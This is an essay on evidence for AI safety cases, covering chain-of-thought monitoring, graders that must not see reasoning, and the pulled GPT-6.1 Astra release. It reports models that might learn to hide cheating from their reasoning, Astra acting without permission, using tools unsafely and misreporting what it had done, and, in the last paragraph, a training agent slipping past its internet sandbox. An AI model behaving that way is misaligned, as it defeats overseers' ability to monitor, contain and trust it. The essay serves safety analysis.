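Some safety arguments rely on a fact about training that tests of the model cannot establish, such as whether the grader could see the model's reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers, usually with help from another model, check this reasoning for signs of an intent to cheat or deceive someone. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's attempts. If the grader can see the reasoning, training may reward reasoning that looks innocent, and the model could learn to cheat without writing down its plan.

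On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for this kind of training as a step towards safety cases for it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of the rules is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. The rule is easy to state exactly:

grade(task, reasoning, answer) = grade(task, other reasoning, answer)

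for every task, every answer and every pair of reasonings. This is a property of the grading code, so engineers can specify it without deciding what the model should do. But they could not check it by questioning the finished model. A model whose reasoning looks innocent may have nothing to hide, or it may have learned to hide it. To find out whether the developers kept the rule, someone has to look at what the grader received.

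Anthropic has disclosed that it broke the rule by mistake more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, collects the cases. In the largest, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in far fewer episodes of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training.

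Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random grader inputs could have caught the large error. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Engineers could also test the equation by changing the reasoning in random episodes, rerunning the grader and checking whether the grade changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it acknowledges that its account of what happened inside Anthropic is speculative.

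Keeping the rule does not guarantee that the reasoning is informative. The Redwood post also includes a guess that the accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. The models sometimes do part of their thinking in the answer, which the grader has to see, and what they learn there could carry over to the chain of thought. A company that wants to rely on this kind of monitoring therefore also needs product evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes testing how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment.

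Outside assessors are now examining both kinds of evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the claims that Apollo will assess. The first is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. The others are that demanding tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. To assess the first claim, Apollo gets access to training data, intermediate versions of models and records of changes to the training. An assessor with access only to the finished model would have little evidence about that claim.

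### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it in September because of how the model behaved. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in other ways, as it was less likely to give up when a task became hard.

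These are all observations of the finished model. A proof that every training step was correct would have helped the engineers look for the cause, but it would have given them no reason to release the model.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning. A reliable record of how the base model was produced would be valuable, because an undetected fault in that model would affect every model built on it.

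### Whether one kind of evidence can replace the other

Pipeline checks are still needed despite the Astra decision, because testing a model before release doesn't replace them. Tests support a claim about new cases only if the test cases did not leak into the training data, and a claim about what users will experience only if users get the tested weights. Running more of the same tests doesn't establish either condition. For example, a model that has memorised the test cases will keep passing them. Other claims, such as those about differential privacy or the rule about graders, concern the training itself, and no test of the finished model can establish them.

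Pipeline checks also save time when something goes wrong. On one production platform that Wen and colleagues cite, engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a training failure escalated to them.

People who would rather trust the pipeline can cite aircraft as a precedent. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a million uses would require about three million tests without a failure, and nobody could run enough tests to support a claim of one in a billion. Aircraft makers face the same problem, so they rely on process evidence to support claims that tests can't.

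In Rushby's formula, verification helps by lowering the chance that a program is imperfect. This doesn't work for a large network, such as a language model or a pedestrian detector, because its developers already know that it makes mistakes. The chance of imperfection is therefore 1, however carefully they verified the pipeline, and the formula gives only the failure rate from the tests. The formula could help with a very small network that has a full specification, but a proof about the weights would then be more convincing than any record of how they were produced.

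A more modest version of the argument is that if earlier models from a company's pipeline behaved well, the next one probably will too. This is a reasonable first guess, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on honesty tests than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

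Developers can still limit the damage from failures that are too rare to find in tests. OpenAI says that when it is less certain how a model will behave, it relies more heavily on monitoring during training and on sandboxes, which restrict what the model can reach. A sandbox is ordinary software with requirements that people can write down, such as that no program inside it can reach the internet, so developers can verify it as they would flight software. Such verification would have been useful on 20 September 2026. Mint reports that an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions that day through a weakness in the system that looks up web addresses, and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run ended about two and a half hours later.
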